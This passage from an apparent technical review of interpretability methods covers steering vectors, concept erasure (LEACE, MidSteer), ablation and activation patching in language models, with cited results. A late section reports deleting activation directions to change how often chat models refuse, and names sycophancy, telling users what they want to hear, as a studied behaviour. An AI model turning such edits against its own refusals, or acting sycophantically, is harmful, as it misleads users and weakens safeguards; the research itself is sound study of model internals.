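They then used the test to correct inference-time intervention, which normally adds the mean difference with the same sign in every selected head. Reversing the sign where the test showed it was needed improved results in 27 of 30 experiments. In Gemma 3 12B, the uncorrected method left truthfulness at 0.71 when steering was supposed to raise it, and increased truthfulness to 0.75 when steering was supposed to lower it. With the corrected signs, the scores were 0.82 and 0.65.

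### Why the same vector works on some inputs only

The effect g·v also varies from input to input because g does. A vector that works on average can have no effect on some prompts and the wrong effect on others. Torop and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues in which steering backfired on 3% to 50% of examples, depending on the model, dataset and layer.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looks for properties of the training activations that predict such failures. It tests the mean difference in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual question pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were better separated along the mean difference.

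Both findings make sense if steering requires the pairs' differences to point in roughly the same direction. A researcher can check this before steering by computing the cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference.

The thesis also compares vectors from seven styles of training prompt. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. This is consistent with the first-order formula, in which any two vectors with the same dot product with g have the same effect on the output. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a vector is the concept's pattern.

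### Reversing a concept instead of adding it

Adding a fixed vector moves activations that already express the concept as far as those that don't. Some methods avoid this by first measuring how much of the concept an activation contains. With s as the mean difference scaled to length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − β(s·h)s

Setting β = 1 removes the component along s, and setting β = 2 reverses it. For centred activations, the β = 1 edit is mean projection, which matches LEACE in the special case that *MidSteer* covers, where the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

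The paper then treats reversal as an optimisation problem of its own. LEACE makes the covariance between the activations and the label zero, and the new method, LEACE-Switch, reverses the sign of that covariance with the smallest mean squared change. For a yes-or-no concept, the result is

x′ = x − 2δŝ

where ŝ is the beamformer's estimate of the concept, as in LEACE. The simple reversal above is again the special case with uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance.

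In the running example, the simple reversal gives (−x₁, x₂) and LEACE-Switch gives (−x₁ + 1.6x₂, x₂). Both swap the two class averages, but the simple reversal changes the correlation within each class from 0.8 to −0.8, which produces combinations of coordinates that are rare in real reviews. LEACE-Switch leaves the within-class covariance unchanged. Since the interference is Gaussian, edited positive reviews then have the same distribution as real negative ones. LEACE-Switch also makes a smaller mean squared change, 5.44 instead of 8.

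Reversal is a poor fit for replacing one concept with another, because it works in both directions. An edit that turned horses into motorcycles in an image generator also turned motorcycles into horses. The method called MidSteer instead requires the edited activations to have the covariance with the source label that the original ones had with the target label. For one source and one target, its formula simplifies to

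x′ = x + (c₂ − c₁) w₁·(x − μ)

where c₁ and c₂ are the covariances of the activations with the source and target labels, and w₁ is the beamformer for c₁. The edit reads the source concept with its filter, removes that much of the source's pattern and adds as much of the target's. In the image generator it still changed horses into motorcycles, but left requested motorcycles almost unchanged.

The researchers also tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama 2 7B Chat. They estimated the concept covariances from 1,000 examples and the overall covariance from 50,000. The table gives results at strength β = 5. Automatic classifiers scored toxicity and helpfulness, and the last column is a score out of 10 for how well the model still wrote about four unrelated concepts.

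| Edit | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Simple reversal | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

Using the covariance clearly protected the model's other abilities. But MidSteer reduced toxicity without making the answers more helpful, so it suppressed one concept without visibly adding the other. The optimality proof applies at β = 1, where the edit meets the covariance condition exactly. At β = 5 the edit overshoots that condition, so the theorem doesn't explain why this strength worked best.

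## What do ablation and activation patching show about the direction a model uses?

Many vectors change a model's output when researchers add them to its activations, including some along which the activations rarely vary on their own. To find which direction a model ordinarily uses, researchers instead remove or replace the amount of the concept already in the activations. In ablation, they remove that amount and check whether the behaviour suffers, which tests whether the model needs the direction. Activation patching tests whether the direction is enough to carry the concept, by substituting the amount from another input and checking whether the output changes to match. Both tests usually read and edit the activation along a single vector, so the difference between filter and pattern affects what their results mean.

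### When deletion changes nothing

Deleting a probe's direction usually leaves enough of the concept for a refitted probe to find. When it does, unchanged performance isn't evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. Jiang points out that if an activation holds two copies of a label and a researcher deletes one, the model's behaviour changes only if later layers read that copy. The other copy remains either way, so neither a change in behaviour nor the lack of one settles whether the model needs the label.

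Jiang trained small networks of several kinds, including transformers and recurrent networks, on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones (parity) and composing permutations. Deleting the probe's direction reduced above-chance accuracy on these two tasks by at most 4.9%. Removing whole subspaces found with INLP reduced it by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%. Deleting one direction therefore understated how much the networks relied on the information the probe detected.

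The larger test may have removed more than parity. Because parity is a yes-or-no concept, removing the mean difference alone would have made it linearly unreadable, yet INLP removed 66 to 100 of the 128 dimensions on average. The random control shows that the networks still worked after losing that many dimensions at random, but INLP chose its dimensions for their relation to the label, and some of them may also have carried other information the networks used. In one run, a network lost no accuracy although refitted probes had fallen almost to chance. It may have used a nonlinear trace of the parity.

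A deletion can also have no effect because it barely changes the activations. For centred activations, the mean squared change equals the variance along the deleted direction. In the running example, this is 0.83 for the filter, 2 for the mean difference and 1.5 for a random direction. Deleting the filter changes the activations least because a good filter points away from directions in which they vary for other reasons.

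This may help explain a result in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), where removing the two to eight dimensions best aligned with a probe did not hurt performance, but removing the same number of random dimensions hurt it substantially. Jiang found a clearer case in Mamba-130M, a pretrained recurrent model. On parity, the probe's direction had no more variance than a random one, and deleting it lowered accuracy by 0.02%. Removing 256 INLP directions eliminated 89% of the above-chance accuracy, compared with 1.3% for 256 random directions.

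Completely deleting a direction at one layer can still leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Later attention heads may copy the concept back from other tokens. Normally inactive components can also take over when researchers disable the usual ones (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). Some researchers therefore delete the direction at every layer.

### When deletion changes the behaviour

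Almost any large enough edit makes a model worse, so a drop in performance has to be compared with the drop from a control edit. The usual control deletes a random direction, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction typically carries a tiny share of the variance. Jiang therefore also used energy-matched controls, which are random directions whose variance is within 20% of the probe direction's. Deleting any of these reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4%. When the networks tracked the depth of nested brackets, deleting the probe's direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by close to a third, so the damage came from that particular direction. But a refitted probe could still read the depth perfectly, so the test didn't show how the transformer would perform without that information.

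The size of the drop also doesn't track the probe's accuracy. In the language model Pythia-160M, which Jiang fine-tuned on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deletion had the largest effect at layer 7. There it caused a drop of 30 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for deleting a random direction.

Elazar and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2020 across six linguistic properties. They used INLP to remove each property from BERT's activations just before the layer that predicts words. BERT's word prediction accuracy was about 94% before any edit.

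| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 94% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Syntactic dependency | 76% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

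Probes read phrase boundaries well, but removing the boundaries did not lower BERT's accuracy. This is better evidence that BERT does not use them than deleting a single direction would give, because INLP kept removing directions until new linear classifiers could find almost no boundary information. The evidence applies only to that point in the network and to words BERT could see. When the words were hidden, removing phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. For syntactic dependencies, the edit removed so much that the comparison with random directions means little, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues later found that the random control did more harm than the edit.

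*LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech test with a much smaller edit. INLP had changed word prediction most at layer 6 of BERT, but LEACE changed it only mildly up to layer 8 and most at layer 11. Much of the harm from INLP at layer 6 probably came from the hundreds of extra dimensions it removed, so that peak is weak evidence of where BERT relies on parts of speech.

Concept scrubbing applies LEACE at every layer, which is possible because LEACE removes so little. The procedure fits an eraser to the first layer's input, applies it, runs that layer on the edited activations, and fits the next eraser to the result. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model would not work reliably, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. The table shows the resulting prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last row is the loss from guessing each token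 by its overall frequency, without context.

| Part of speech erased at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

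*LEACE* takes the gap between the LEACE and random rows as strong evidence that the models rely on part of speech, and attributes the gap between LEACE and SAL to collateral damage from SAL. The last row suggests that LEACE causes collateral damage too. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still predict at least as well as a baseline that uses only token frequencies, but the two largest Pythia models did considerably worse after LEACE. The random control doesn't detect this damage because random subspaces match the edit in number of dimensions but not in variance. The LLaMA results are more convincing, though they may also include some general damage.

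### Deleting a behaviour's direction

More recently, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested a behaviour instead of a linguistic property. Jalal-Kamali gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 mildly awkward requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model answered some and replied to others with a clarifying question, which the paper calls a derailment. Using half of the requests, Jalal-Kamali computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations at layer 40. He then removed that direction at all 80 layers while the model responded to the other half, and repeated the test with the halves swapped.

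| Derailments among 50 requests | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21 | 23 |
| Mean difference deleted | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction deleted | 19 | 23 |

The mean-difference directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82. A ridge probe's directions had a similarity of only 0.29, although the probe separated held-out requests about as well. Adding the mean difference to the activations at layer 40 raised the derailment rate from 40% to as much as 86%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero.

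It is less clear that deletion worked by hiding the concept. Jalal-Kamali set the component along the direction to zero, which may be closer to the typical value for answered requests than to the overall average. Deletion would then also steer the model towards answering. Nearly all the requests that changed switched to an answer (14 of 16 in the first split, with the other 2 switching to a derailment, and all 18 in the second). This fits both accidental steering and a model that answers by default when it gets no signal to do otherwise. Setting the component to its average would help distinguish these explanations. The random directions were also not matched for variance, although deleting them did change the wording of most responses.

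An informal test from April 2026 compared deleting the mean difference with deleting a logistic-regression probe's direction in several chat models. It covered refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In Llama-3, deleting either direction changed how often the model refused, but only deleting the mean difference affected sycophancy. In Gemma-2, deleting the probe's direction had the expected effect on refusal, while deleting the mean difference moved the refusal rate three percentage points the wrong way. In Mistral-7B, deleting the mean difference failed, and deleting the probe's direction failed at three of the four training checkpoints tested. Adding the directions reportedly steered the models in every case, so a direction's success at steering did not predict whether deleting it would work.

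Each failure has a plausible explanation. The experimenter attributes the failure in Gemma-2 to a confounder, such as formality or length, that made up much of the mean difference. The probe's failure on sycophancy in Llama-3 is expected from the residue formula, since deleting the probe's direction leaves part of the mean difference in place. An edit that reads along the probe and subtracts along the mean difference would address the residue but not the confounder. The experimenter didn't try this edit, and tested only a few models and two behaviours, which is too few to say which failure is more common.

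### Patching with one vector or two

Patching can replace anything from a single neuron to a whole layer, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats many of these variants as patches of a subspace. Like deletion, patching can change the output just by disrupting the model. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied an early training checkpoint of Pythia-160M on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model preferred the repeated name, John, to the correct one, Mary. Replacing the activations at the repeated name's second mention with those from a sentence that had a different name in that position raised the correct name's score by 0.953 relative to the repeated name's. Replacing them with random vectors of the same length raised it by 0.920, so almost none of the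 effect came from the content of the other sentence.

Patching along one direction can add a vector that points in a different direction from the actual difference between two activations. In the running example, suppose the activations h of a negative review and g of a positive review differ only in sentiment, with g − h = (2, 0). The usual patch along a vector u of length 1 adds u(u·(g − h)). Along the filter's direction, this is about (1.22, −0.98), the same misdirected vector as in steering with the filter.

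An oblique patch reads along the filter and writes along the pattern:

h′ = h + δ w·(g − h)/(w·δ)

Here it adds (2, 0), so h′ equals g. The formula is the LEACE edit, but with the reading from another input instead of the average reading.

Two real reviews would also differ in length, topic and so on, and some of that difference would affect the reading vector's output. The table gives the resulting error when the interference in one review is independent of the interference in the other.

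| Reads along | Writes along | Vector added for a pure change in sentiment | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Filter | (1.22, −0.98) | 0.66 |
| Mean difference | Mean difference | (2, 0) | 1.41 |
| Filter | Mean difference | (2, 0) | 0.85 |

Patching along the filter gives the smallest random error, but it adds the wrong vector every time. Patching along the mean difference adds the right vector on average, but it also copies more information about the other review's length and topic. The oblique patch adds the right vector with less of that unwanted information.

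When a patch uses the filter both to read the concept and to change it, the added vector's component along the pattern is only cos²θ times as long as the real change, where θ is the angle between the filter and the pattern. In the running example, θ is about 39 degrees, so the patch produces 61% of the change. At 85 degrees, it would produce less than 1%, even if the filter read the concept without error.

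### Birth years in Llama 2

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested one-vector patches on the birth years of famous people in Llama-2-7B. They ran the model on a prompt about one person, say one born in the 1920s, and replaced the activation's component along a chosen direction with its value for another person, say one born in the 1980s. They then compared the model's predicted decade with the second person's.

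Two of the directions came from regression probes, one fitted by ordinary least squares and one with a ridge penalty. The third came from distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns from the results of patching instead of from a probe. As *MIB* (2025) describes it, DAS rotates the activation into new coordinates, swaps the first k of them between two inputs, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the output matches what a proposed causal explanation predicts. A version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many coordinates to swap. Emneby and colleagues used k = 1.

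| Direction | Probe error | Patching error | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

Both errors are mean squared errors, but the probe error is calculated with birth year scaled to a variance of 1, while the patching error is in squared decades. With no patch, the patching error was 13.7, so patching along the least-squares probe had no overall effect, even though that probe read birth years best on the data used to fit it.

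Emneby and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise, which distorts an unpenalised filter most where the activations barely vary. The best ridge penalty they tested is equivalent to diagonal loading with ε = 1.25.

Using one vector for both roles probably explains part of the failure too. As a rough guide, suppose that birth year moves the activations along the DAS direction and that the output responds only to movement along it. By the cos²θ rule, a patch along the least-squares direction would then produce under 1% of the change, and one along the ridge direction about 80%. The patch also makes a much smaller step along the least-squares direction, where the activations for two people typically differ by about 0.2, compared with 2.8 along the ridge direction and 4.1 along the DAS direction. The least-squares probe does predict birth year, though. When the researchers fitted it on 80%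 of the people, its error on the rest was 0.38, so it explained roughly 60% of the variation in birth year.

Their other experiment is stronger evidence because it had no sampling noise. They used a small transformer trained to predict the output of a three-state random process, and fitted probes to every possible input of up to eight symbols. The least-squares probe's estimates of the hidden-state probabilities had about a fortieth of the ridge probe's error, but steering along its weights still had virtually no effect, while steering along the ridge probe's weights worked well.

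Emneby and colleagues cite Haufe and colleagues' warning about inferring signal from a decoder's weights, but they did not convert the least-squares filter to its pattern and write along the pattern. They ran DAS within the 100 principal directions to which the Llama probe gave the most weight, and found no direction that changed the output. That search also used the same vector for reading and writing, so it doesn't rule out reading in that subspace and writing elsewhere.

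The pattern may not be the best choice for a one-vector patch either. As the ridge penalty grows, the probe turns towards the covariance between activations and birth year, which is the usual estimate of the pattern, but patching in Llama improved only up to a certain penalty and then got worse. This could be because the estimated pattern works well for writing but picks up too much unrelated variance when used for reading. One principal direction in these activations has a variance of 25,570, so a vector with a cosine of 0.02 to it would pick up a variance of about 10 from that direction alone, more than the whole variance along the DAS direction. The best single vector would then be an intermediate one. An oblique patch would avoid this compromise by reading along one vector and writing along another, and the activations for this experiment would be enough to test it.

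### Directions trained on patching

If reading and writing a concept require different vectors, one can look for the best compromise by training a single vector to make patches succeed. In an early forum post, Fabien, a researcher at the auditing organisation SaferAI, trained a direction in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences that differed only in "he" or "she". The goal was for a patch along this direction to make the model's predictions for one sentence match those for the other. The trained direction worked on harder sentences and on French ones, while the directions from probes and from the output's gradient did not. R-LACE, whose direction for a yes-or-no concept should be close to the mean difference, did nearly as well as the trained direction.

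Fabien pointed out that a high success rate doesn't show the direction carries only gender, since a direction that carried everything would score perfectly. He later became less confident in the method. It did much worse than deleting the mean difference when he generated the training pairs automatically, and deleting the direction it found did not consistently reduce bias on standard tests.

Makelov and colleagues describe a more basic problem, which they call an interpretability illusion. A trained vector can combine two unrelated directions. Activations vary with the concept along the "disconnected" direction, but this variation doesn't affect the rest of the model. Changes along the "dormant" direction would affect the output, but activations don't normally vary along it. Patching along the combined vector uses the difference along the disconnected direction to shift the activations along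 the dormant one, so the output changes as if the model normally used the vector.

Their toy network turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which is x. The first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. Let u = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and patch from an input x′. The activation becomes

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The patch succeeds completely without touching the third coordinate, which normally carries x to the output. It also produces a nonzero second coordinate, which no ordinary input does.

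They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier work had shown that the model passes on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP layer in its ninth block contributes little to this. They trained one DAS direction inside that MLP layer and another in the residual stream after the same block, then measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

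| Patch | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, patching the trained direction worked far better than replacing the whole activation, and removing the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore eliminated most of its effect. Those weights ignore at least three quarters of the layer's dimensions, so many directions there are disconnected from the model's output. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so a successful patch there is weak evidence of what the layer has learned. The residual stream is less prone to this problem because everything the model computes at that position passes through it.

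### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next layer, so a good representation of a concept will usually have a disconnected part. Even the third coordinate in the toy network has one. When they remove the disconnected part from (0, 0, 1) and patch with the shorter vector that remains, x = 1 and x′ = 5 give an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the coordinate that carries x would fail the test.

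This calculation depends on leaving the vector short. Makelov and colleagues patch along the subspace it spans, which means scaling it back to length 1, and the output is then 5. The reply says that rescaling would widen the gap, but it removes the gap. The test still doesn't separate the faithful vector from the supposedly illusory one in the toy network, because both pass. The output there depends on only one combination of coordinates, so both vectors become (0, 2, 1)/√5 once the disconnected part is removed and the rest is rescaled. Without rescaling, the illusory vector keeps more of its effect than the faithful one, 40% compared with 20%. The test should be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer passes on 768 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels in their toy network are arbitrary, since rotating its activations can swap the faithful and illusory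 directions.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The trained MLP direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The 46.7% figure comes from a ratio of preferences, which can be large even when the probabilities barely change. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model has lost half of its preference but still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that shifts the preference by half matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

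The reply makes a stronger case about another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained directions to make GPT-2 XL replace one fact with another, such as giving Rome instead of Paris as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may simply produce the answer it was trained to produce. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

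Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names and got nearly the same results. Their patches changed the answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The two groups mainly disagree about what to call a direction that works only through a normally inactive route. The result for the whole MLP layer seems decisive on the question of which direction the model ordinarily uses. If replacing everything in the layer doesn't move the output towards the other name, the layer doesn't normally carry the name's position to the output.

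*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) raises a doubt about the residual-stream direction as well, because patching along it also had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation. A large effect doesn't show that a direction is the one along which the concept varies. A short derivation shows how training can inflate the effect. Let r be the gradient of the output and Δ = g − h the full difference between two activations. To first order, replacing the whole activation changes the output by r·Δ, and patching along u changes it by (r·u)(u·Δ). The largest value of this over all u of length 1 is

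½(‖r‖‖Δ‖ + r·Δ)

which is never less than r·Δ. The best u lies halfway between r and Δ, so it is a compromise between a vector that affects the output and the direction in which the activations really moved. When r and Δ are perpendicular, the whole patch does nothing, but the best one-vector patch still has an effect of ½‖r‖‖Δ‖. In the toy network, the best direction moves the output 2.08 times as far as replacing the whole activation.

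The training objective therefore affects this kind of inflation. Makelov and colleagues trained their directions to push the preference between two names as far as possible, which rewards inflation. Emneby and colleagues trained theirs to match the second person's decade, so overshooting counted as an error. Their direction could still include a dormant part because they checked only the output.

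An oblique patch along the true pattern can't be inflated in this way. For a pure change in the concept it adds δ, so it has the same effect as replacing the whole activation. In GPT-2's MLP layer it would have had almost no effect, like the whole patch. If the pattern is wrong, for example because the mean difference also contains length, the patch will add length to the activation, and the output may change because of that instead. The oblique patch also can't identify which coordinates the later layers use. In the toy network the pattern is (1, 0, 1), so the patch changes the first and third coordinates together, and a researcher would have to edit them separately to discover that only the third affects the output.
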